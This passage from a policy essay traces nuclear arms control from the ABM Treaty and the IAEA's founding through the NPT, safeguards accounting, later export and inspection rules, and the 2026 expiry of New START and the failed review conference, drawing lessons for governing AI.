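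The ABM Treaty restrained a technology before either country had deployed much of it, although the technology's usefulness was in doubt. The US Senate had saved the American system by a single vote in 1969. SALT I did not restrain MIRVs. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles without adding a launcher, and the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs of its own. According to Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, the world's nuclear stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in 1986, 14 years after the agreement.

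## International inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1953 to 1974

In the 1950s and 1960s, the superpowers could not agree to stop building nuclear weapons, but they gradually agreed that other countries should not have them. Both believed, according to the Carnegie Endowment, that more nuclear-armed countries would directly raise the risk of nuclear use. This led to the IAEA, which Altman cited to the Senate as a precedent for AI, and the NPT, which gave the IAEA's inspectors most of their work.

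### A bank for uranium

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower said that knowledge of the bomb was spreading and that no country could keep it secret. He proposed an international agency that would collect uranium and fissile material from governments' stocks and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming.

Fissile material placed in the bank would be unavailable for bombs. The United States had far more of it than the Soviet Union, so it could contribute several times as much and still keep its lead. The plan also needed no inspectors on Soviet territory, which made it easier to propose than anything since 1946. According to APS's *Can Nuclear Proliferation be Stopped?*, Eisenhower was confident that governments could keep the military uses under control.

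Eisenhower's plan was to help countries acquire nuclear technology and then check what they did with it, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have kept dangerous plants out of national control. Soviet diplomats correctly objected in 1954 that reactors would produce bomb material along with electricity.

The IAEA's Statute entered into force in July 1957. On paper it gave inspectors access at all times to places, records and people, but only in projects that the agency supported or that governments asked it to inspect. India argued during the negotiations that inspections would burden the countries that needed help and leave the advanced ones alone. The Soviet Union largely sided with India until about 1963.

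Countries made very little use of the bank. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Countries that wanted a reactor could usually get one directly from a supplier on easier terms, and the United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of them. The agency's first customer was Japan, which received three tonnes of natural uranium from Canada in 1959.

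### Inspectors who mostly watched

The IAEA's first safeguards rules, adopted in 1961, covered only small reactors. A broader system followed in 1965, and the agency extended it in 1966 and 1968 to plants that process nuclear fuel. The text, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describes peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material.

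These safeguards applied to particular items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel. A government could accept inspectors at that reactor and build another nearby that the inspectors had no right to enter. Some early exports were not inspected at all. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it, both in return for a promise of peaceful use. The plutonium in India's 1974 test came from CIRUS.

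The inspectors also had few tools. In 1969 they first inspected a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The plant was at West Valley, New York, and the American government had volunteered fuel from two reactors as a trial. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the inspectors mostly watched the staff take measurements and copied readings from the operator's own instruments. The plant was already running, so they could not ask for design changes that would have made it easier to check.

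West Valley's commercial customers were stricter. Electricity companies paid according to how much material the plant recovered from their fuel, so they sent agents to witness the measurements, and some agents took samples to independent laboratories. The IAEA later adopted many of these methods.

Carl Robichaud, who wrote the Asterisk essay on non-proliferation, argues that people who want to govern AI should not despair if the initial rules look feeble, because nuclear rules also started weak and became stronger after warning signs. He says this took three decades.

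### How the superpowers came to a treaty

In 1958, Ireland began asking the UN General Assembly for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961. The main obstacle to a treaty was West Germany. The United States was considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that might let West German officers share control of nuclear weapons.

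Serious talks started in Geneva in 1965, and the United States dropped the shared fleet proposal the following year. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts, but left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other governments then won some changes. Mexico pressed for firmer language on peaceful technology and disarmament, and Italy did not want to commit itself permanently. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

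### The bargain, article by article

**Article I** forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. An ally can still host the weapons as long as the owner keeps control, so American bombs stayed in West Germany and several other NATO countries.

In **Article II**, members without nuclear weapons make the matching promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire one. The article does not define when preparation becomes manufacture. A member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, and Robichaud points out that a country can therefore come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking the rules. Barnard and colleagues had rejected this kind of arrangement in 1946 because inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions.

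**Article III** requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* quotes their "exclusive purpose", which is to verify that the state is keeping its promises under the treaty. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere in the country, so a government could no longer keep one reactor under inspection and another outside it. Members must also require safeguards when they export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

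Each member without nuclear weapons had 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring its inspection agreement into force, but 12 still had none in December 2018, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections. West Germany and Japan complained that this would put their industries at a disadvantage, and in December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors.

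Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and information. It was the main inducement for countries giving up the bomb. It also means the treaty helps spread some of the skills a bomb programme needs.

Article VI of the treaty commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Several non-nuclear states wanted specific steps, such as a complete test ban, but the superpowers refused. The article therefore has no deadline or inspectors, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986.

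Under Article IX, the treaty took effect once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had ratified it. The article also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition.

Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but does not need their permission. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. The article also limited the treaty to 25 years unless members extended it, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

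The treaty's cut-off date had already passed when governments signed, so no country could gain nuclear-weapon status by hurrying to test. India exploded a device in 1974 and is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. India could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did in 1991 after dismantling its six bombs. Changing the definition would need the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states, among others.

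The treaty does not give the five recognised nuclear-weapon states a permanent right to their weapons, and Article VI commits them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. But it does not make their weapons illegal, and in practice they have kept their status. A late rule of this kind favours whoever crossed the threshold before the cut-off, and the superpowers probably would not have written the treaty without that advantage.

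### What the 1972 model agreement requires

Diplomats negotiated a standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its objectives are the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Like the 1946 plan, it provides warning of cheating but relies on governments to stop it.

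The state first sends the IAEA a list of all the nuclear material that its agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It also describes the design of each plant, and inspectors may visit to check the description. Full safeguards do not apply to uranium in mines or ore-processing plants. They start when the material is pure enough to make into fuel or enrich, whereas Barnard and colleagues had wanted control to start at the mine.

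The state and the agency then divide each plant into "material balance areas" and keep accounts for each one, much as a shop keeps track of stock. The staff measure what enters and leaves, and from time to time they measure everything inside. The gap between the books and the measured stock is the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

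Suppose an area opens with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. According to its records, 600 kilograms should remain. If the staff find 597, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, but it could also be dust in the equipment or an error in the scales.

Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements and samples, and check the calibration of instruments. They put seals on containers so they don't have to remeasure the contents on every visit, and use cameras, radiation monitors and motion detectors to watch for unreported movements. The IAEA glossary of safeguards terms lists tricks they have to look for, such as dummy fuel assemblies, invented losses, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection.

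Governments accepted all this partly because the model agreement protects them from inspectors. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets. A state can object to particular inspectors. It can also, by arrangement with the agency, take nuclear material out of safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as fuel for a submarine reactor.

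A *special inspection* can go beyond the usual places if the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate. If the agency's governing board concludes that inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it may report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that anyone is building a bomb. In this the agreement resembles the "red light" of 1946, but only for material the inspectors know about. A state could evade it by hiding an entire plant, and Iraq's secret programme later led the IAEA to add the Additional Protocol.

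### How much plutonium matters

The IAEA's unit of concern is the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The table combines the glossary's quantities and conversion times with the detection goals in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005), a critical paper by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already prepared and tested everything else.

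| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

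A well-prepared state could therefore finish the metal parts for a plutonium bomb before the inspectors were due to notice the theft. It would still have to assemble the weapon, but the warning could be very short.

### A plant with 80 kilograms of uncertainty

Most reactors are fairly easy to inspect, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that an inspector can count. A reprocessing plant turns the same fuel into liquids and powders, which staff have to measure because they can't count them. Some of the plutonium sticks to pipes or ends up in the waste.

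A plant about the size of the one designed for Rokkasho in northern Japan handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the measurements have an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the annual balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, each equal to only 0.1 per cent of the annual flow.

Suppose the 80 kilograms is a standard deviation, the usual measure of random spread. A plant with no theft would then appear to have lost or gained more than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would set off that alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than no theft at all. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the theft would have to reach 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs.

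Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of MIT did this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kilograms. An NRC study likewise found that plants handling 8 to 10 tonnes a year would need extra capability to meet the detection goals.

More frequent accounting helps because less plutonium passes through between checks. With a balance every ten days, about 219 kilograms pass through each time. The 1 per cent uncertainty is then 2.2 kilograms, and the same formula gives a detectable loss of about 7 kilograms, just under one significant quantity. However, the calculation leaves out the sometimes large errors in measuring plutonium still inside the equipment.

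Frequent checks are less effective against a thief who takes a little at a time. If the errors in the ten-day balances were independent, many would cancel out, and the uncertainty over a year would be about 13 kilograms. But a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, and those errors add up to the full 80 kilograms again.

Emptying a large plant and measuring its contents takes about a week, so operators can't do it every ten days. At Rokkasho, engineers instead estimate the plutonium inside the running equipment from sensors and models, and inspectors check the estimates about three times a month. The site has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 camera systems and a laboratory for the inspectors' samples. Inspectors also watched the calibration of important tanks and used a laser scanner to record the layout of pipes, so they could later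 look for changes.

These measures give inspectors several independent ways to catch a theft that the accounts would miss. A thief would have to get the plutonium past radiation detectors and cameras while keeping the plant's operating data consistent. But Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that measurement alone could never reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a plant of this size. Lyman reports that members of the team behind the Rokkasho system credited its success mainly to full cooperation from Japan and the operator, which inspectors could not expect from a hostile government.

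Real plants have had large discrepancies. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it apparently dust inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms.

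A broken pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium before anyone noticed in 2005. The plutonium never left the building. The plant's accounting staff noticed the problem before its safety instruments detected it, but this took about eight months, and the goal for detecting a theft was one month.

The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the University of Texas, concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect in time the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants. This weakness is serious but concerns a small number of plants. Most member states have no separated plutonium, and inspectors can verify most of their nuclear material by counting it.

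### Late for five states, early for most others

As with the Seabed Treaty, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty was easiest for countries that had nothing to dismantle. The five nuclear-weapon states already had factories, laboratories and military plans for the bomb, and the treaty did not require them to give up any of these by a set date. China and France still did not join until 1992.

Most other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no bomb programme to give up and could let inspectors in because they had little to hide. According to Asterisk, the treaty's membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

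Some countries, though, were still deciding whether to build the bomb when the treaty came. About a dozen had seriously considered or pursued it since the 1950s, beginning with Sweden, Canada and Australia. Sweden had done more than a decade of research that would have helped it build a bomb. These countries are the best test of the treaty, because they could probably have built one and some of their officials wanted to.

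### Kennedy's forecast and the outcome

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Realtime1960s, a digest of news from the period, reports a more specific version from the same evening, of ten countries by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and his numbers were an estimate of what might happen without an agreement. The smaller number today does not by itself prove him wrong, because governments later adopted both the test ban and the NPT. His warning had some basis in a secret study that McNamara had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought others would follow as the cost fell.

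By 1973, only China and Israel on McNamara's list had built nuclear weapons. India tested a device the next year and South Africa later built six bombs, so half the list eventually went nuclear. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. The list was a good guide to which countries could build a bomb, but a poorer guide to which would choose to.

Other forecasters also overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. The scholar Moeed Yusuf reviewed predictions from 1949 to 1964 and found that most classified and academic studies considered further spread inevitable. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted building the bomb once it was able to, but he was generalising from only three countries that had built one when he wrote his pamphlet. After India's test in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might follow.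 Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built a bomb since.

The four countries on McNamara's list that stayed non-nuclear all joined the NPT in the 1970s. India and Israel never joined, and South Africa joined only after disarming. This pattern could mean that the treaty held countries back, or only that countries that wanted a bomb refused to sign.

### Testing whether the treaty made the difference

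Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations with statistics. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the think tank CSIS, counts 13 quantitative studies of the question. Six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to measure the treaty's effect in 2016. Each of their observations covered one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then used that estimate and other characteristics to pair members with very similar non-members. If two countries were equally inclined to join but only one did, a difference in their later behaviour is more likely to come from the treaty.

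Among countries that faced threats and had the capacity to build a bomb, non-members had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with an estimated 1.14 per cent for members. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, about 50 per cent of the non-members would start a weapons programme, compared with about 11 per cent of the members. That is a very large effect for a treaty that members can leave on three months' notice.

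CSIS objects that no pairing can fully solve the problem, because governments choose whether to join and hide their reasons. Some never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. In some countries, a new leader with nuclear ambitions inherited a predecessor's promise and found it hard to break. These governments all look alike in the data, because one that wants a bomb has every reason to pretend it doesn't.

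The data are also limited, because so few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's result. Historians often disagree about when a secret programme began or ended. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. That makes their estimate the best available, though a government's private intentions could be such a factor.

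Alliances made it easier for countries to decide against a bomb, which is Robichaud's main explanation for the small number of nuclear states. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia if they gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in eastern Europe. West Germany, Japan and Australia, three of the four countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb, were American allies. The fourth, Sweden, was neutral, but by the mid-1960s its armed forces had come to prefer spending the money on conventional weapons, and the case for a bomb had weakened before it signed the treaty.

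Taiwan's case is evidence against giving the treaty most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan ratified it in 1970 but continued secret weapons research. The United States, which Taiwan depended on for its defence, made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. In South Korea, President Park Chung-hee started a weapons programme in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew some of its troops. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, and in early 1976 it dropped plans to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States called the whole alliance into question.

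Defenders of the treaty can answer that it made American pressure more effective. Washington could ask Taiwan to keep a promise instead of demanding a special favour, and IAEA inspectors had helped raise suspicions about what Taiwan was doing. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes this as the optimists' argument about information, which holds that cheating becomes riskier when members know more about each other's activities. The treaty also gave neighbours a way to renounce the bomb together. Japan would have found it harder to stay non-nuclear if South Korea and Taiwan had built nuclear weapons.

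The optimists add that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. That is a good record, although North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member.

The treaty and the alliances therefore worked together more than they competed, and it may be impossible to separate their effects. The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear-armed states, but by less than the difference between the 25 Kennedy feared and today's nine, since some of those countries were already losing interest. It also had the support of two superpowers that could protect or punish most of the countries concerned, and a late treaty without such support would probably have achieved less.

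## Rules added after failures, and rules lost, 1974 to 2026

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert, which it described as a peaceful explosive. The test did not break the NPT because India had never joined the treaty. Other governments responded with new rules on nuclear exports. Over the next thirty years they added more rules after a reactor accident, a hidden weapons programme and a smuggling ring. Most of those rules still apply, but the treaties that limited American and Russian arsenals have all ended, the last in February 2026.

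### India's test and the exporters

In September 1974, NPT members that sold nuclear equipment published a list, begun in 1971, of items that a buyer could have only under IAEA inspection. But France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty. In 1975 seven exporters, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and by January 1976 they had agreed on common guidelines. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

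Under the guidelines, a buyer had to promise not to use the imports for any nuclear explosive, which ruled out India's excuse. The buyer also had to accept inspectors, guard the material, and get the seller's consent before passing sensitive items on. The exporters promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

Each member writes the guidelines, which are not a treaty, into its own export law, and the group cannot punish a member that ignores them. In 1978 France backed out of a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, but West Germany went ahead with a deal to supply Brazil with both enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers outside the NPT could still keep inspectors out of plants they had not imported. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 closed that gap for American exports. When the United States then stopped sending fuel to India's Tarapur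 power station, France supplied it. The group as a whole did not require buyers to open every nuclear site to inspectors until 1992, and in 2008, at American urging, it exempted India.

According to Asterisk, such controls held up surprisingly well because they made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build. Pakistan still built one, largely by buying centrifuge parts from many companies instead of a whole plant from one government.

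### Chernobyl and the duty to report

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for nearly three days. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, found radioactive contamination on their shoes that had not come from their plant. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

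Experts meeting at the IAEA that summer drafted two conventions in four weeks, and governments adopted both on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect a month later. If an accident could send a dangerous amount of radiation across a border, the convention requires the country to tell its neighbours "forthwith", to say when and where the accident happened, and to keep them informed. The second convention, on assistance, took effect in February 1987. It settles in advance who directs foreign helpers and who pays them, but does not oblige anyone to send help.

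The experts could work so fast because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet Union had not followed them.

Neither convention would have prevented the explosion. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries regulate their reactors, took effect only in October 1996. Its members report to each other every three years and answer questions, but it has no inspectors and sets no detailed standards for reactor design.

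### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. Through the 1980s Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in Tuwaitha buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter. One of their methods used large magnets to separate the isotopes, as Oak Ridge had done during the Manhattan Project. Western experts had thought this method too inefficient for anyone to try again.

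The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June they photographed trucks carrying away parts of the enrichment machines while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. According to Asterisk, the IAEA also learned in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

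Ordinary inspections had checked whether a government's list of nuclear material was correct, but not whether it was complete. In February 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors could demand a special inspection at a site a government had not declared. It also told governments to report new plants when they decided to build them, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived.

Inspectors still had to know where to look. The Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997, gives them more to work with:

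- The government must declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts and some research, as well as its uranium mines and the use of every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting.
- They can wipe surfaces with cloths and have laboratories look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

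The protocol applies only to countries whose governments accept it. It took effect in the European Union's non-nuclear members in 2004, 13 years after the discovery in Iraq, and is now in force in about 140 countries. Syria had not accepted the protocol, and the IAEA learned of a reactor there only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. A government that wants to hide something has good reason to refuse the protocol, so the clean record of the countries that accepted it makes it look more effective than it is. But other governments can also use a refusal to decide where to direct their intelligence agencies.

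### Khan's network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took them to Pakistan's bomb programme. From about 1987 he and his partners sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ordered parts from workshops in several countries and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, most of them made in Malaysia. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

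The NPT binds governments, so a private seller in a country with weak export laws might break no law. Malaysian police found that the factory had done nothing illegal. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to outlaw the private manufacture, possession and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to guard related materials, and to control their export.

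The resolution bound all 191 UN members at once, without any national vote. Putting it into effect took longer, and Malaysia did not pass its export-control law until 2010. A committee collects governments' reports and matches countries with offers of help, but it cannot inspect or fine anyone. Some governments objected that 15 countries had in effect legislated for everyone else.

### Why some rules took months and others took years

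| Failure | Response | Time from exposure | Earlier draft? | Consent needed | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's test, 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines, 1976 | 20 months | In part | Seven exporters | Exporters and their customers |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification convention in force, 1986 | 6 months | Yes | Three countries | Almost nobody |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Nuclear safety convention in force, 1996 | 10 years | In part | 22 countries, 17 of them with reactors | Countries with reactors |
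| Iraq's programme, 1991 | Ruling on special inspections, 1992 | 8 months | Yes, in existing agreements | The IAEA's board | Countries under suspicion |
| Iraq's programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years | No | The board, then each country | Countries with large civilian industries |
| Khan's network, 2004 | Resolution 1540, 2004 | 12 weeks | Yes | The Security Council | Countries without export laws |

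Chernobyl and Iraq each led to a quick rule and a slow one, so the size of the shock cannot explain the difference in speed. The quick rules had a text ready, needed few governments to agree, and demanded little of countries that had done nothing wrong. The Additional Protocol, by contrast, required Germany and Japan to open more of their research and industry to inspectors because of what Iraq had done.

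Six responses are too few to separate these causes, which mostly occurred together. The burden on governments seems to have mattered a great deal, though. The negotiators of the nuclear safety convention could draw on standards the IAEA had been publishing for years, but they were asking governments to let others criticise their reactors. Preparation helped most where the rule placed little burden on the governments adopting it. The permanent members of the Security Council had been discussing drafts of Resolution 1540 for months before Khan confessed, and most of the burden fell on countries outside the Council.

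Counting from the date of exposure makes the responses to Iraq and Khan look faster than they were. Iraq's secret programme ran for most of a decade before inspectors found it, and Khan's network made its first known sale about 17 years before the resolution.

### North Korea's exit

The IAEA first used its 1992 ruling to demand a special inspection in North Korea. Samples from the nuclear centre at Yongbyon suggested that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites that it thought held waste from that work. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

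North Korea suspended that notice in June, just before it took effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

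Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating in 1992, fourteen years before its first nuclear test, so the warning system worked. But other governments could not agree on a response. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. NPT members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was valid. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

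### A test ban that 44 countries had to ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had left out. It takes effect only when all 44 named countries, those with nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Even if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be about 10 per cent. The NPT named only three countries that had to ratify.

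The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The treaty has still been useful. Its members built a worldwide network of seismographs and other sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests, and no other country has openly tested since India and Pakistan in 1998. But this restraint is only a norm, and it is under strain. American officials accused China of a secret test in 2020, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), an Arms Control Association report from the conference.

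### The end of limits on the largest arsenals

| Treaty | In force | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it |
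| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side, as the treaty counted them | It reached its final expiry date |

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. In 1963, 24 years before the treaty, Khrushchev had refused even three inspections a year. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from its 1986 peak to about 12,000 warheads. The end of the Cold War explains much of that fall, but the treaties let each side check that the other was also making cuts.

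These treaties were easy to leave. Either country could withdraw from the ABM or INF Treaty on six months' notice. New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) said this left American and Russian long-range weapons without limits for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) described a stalemate in which Russia had offered to keep the main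 limits for a time, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, blamed the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China since the treaty expired (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

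Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to start a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but it set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. China has only about 600 warheads, so the three countries lack the rough equality that helped the superpowers reach agreement in 1972.

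Older rules still bar the United States and Russia from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere or putting them in orbit, and the two countries still have an agreement to warn each other of missile launches. But no treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons either country may have.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed statement, as did the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States insisted on a line that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president then tried to save at least a decision on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham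 House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of what was removed, including a successor to New START, a halt to producing fissile material, and the principle that making the treaty permanent did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently. The draft also lost a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. Kimball finds a growing consensus that machines must not replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, but no agreed definitions or way to hold anyone to it.

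The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations, because the treaty, which has 191 members by the UN's count, does not depend on these statements. The conference's president still called a third failure "disastrous". Members can next agree on improvements at a review conference in 2031.

### Iran since the war

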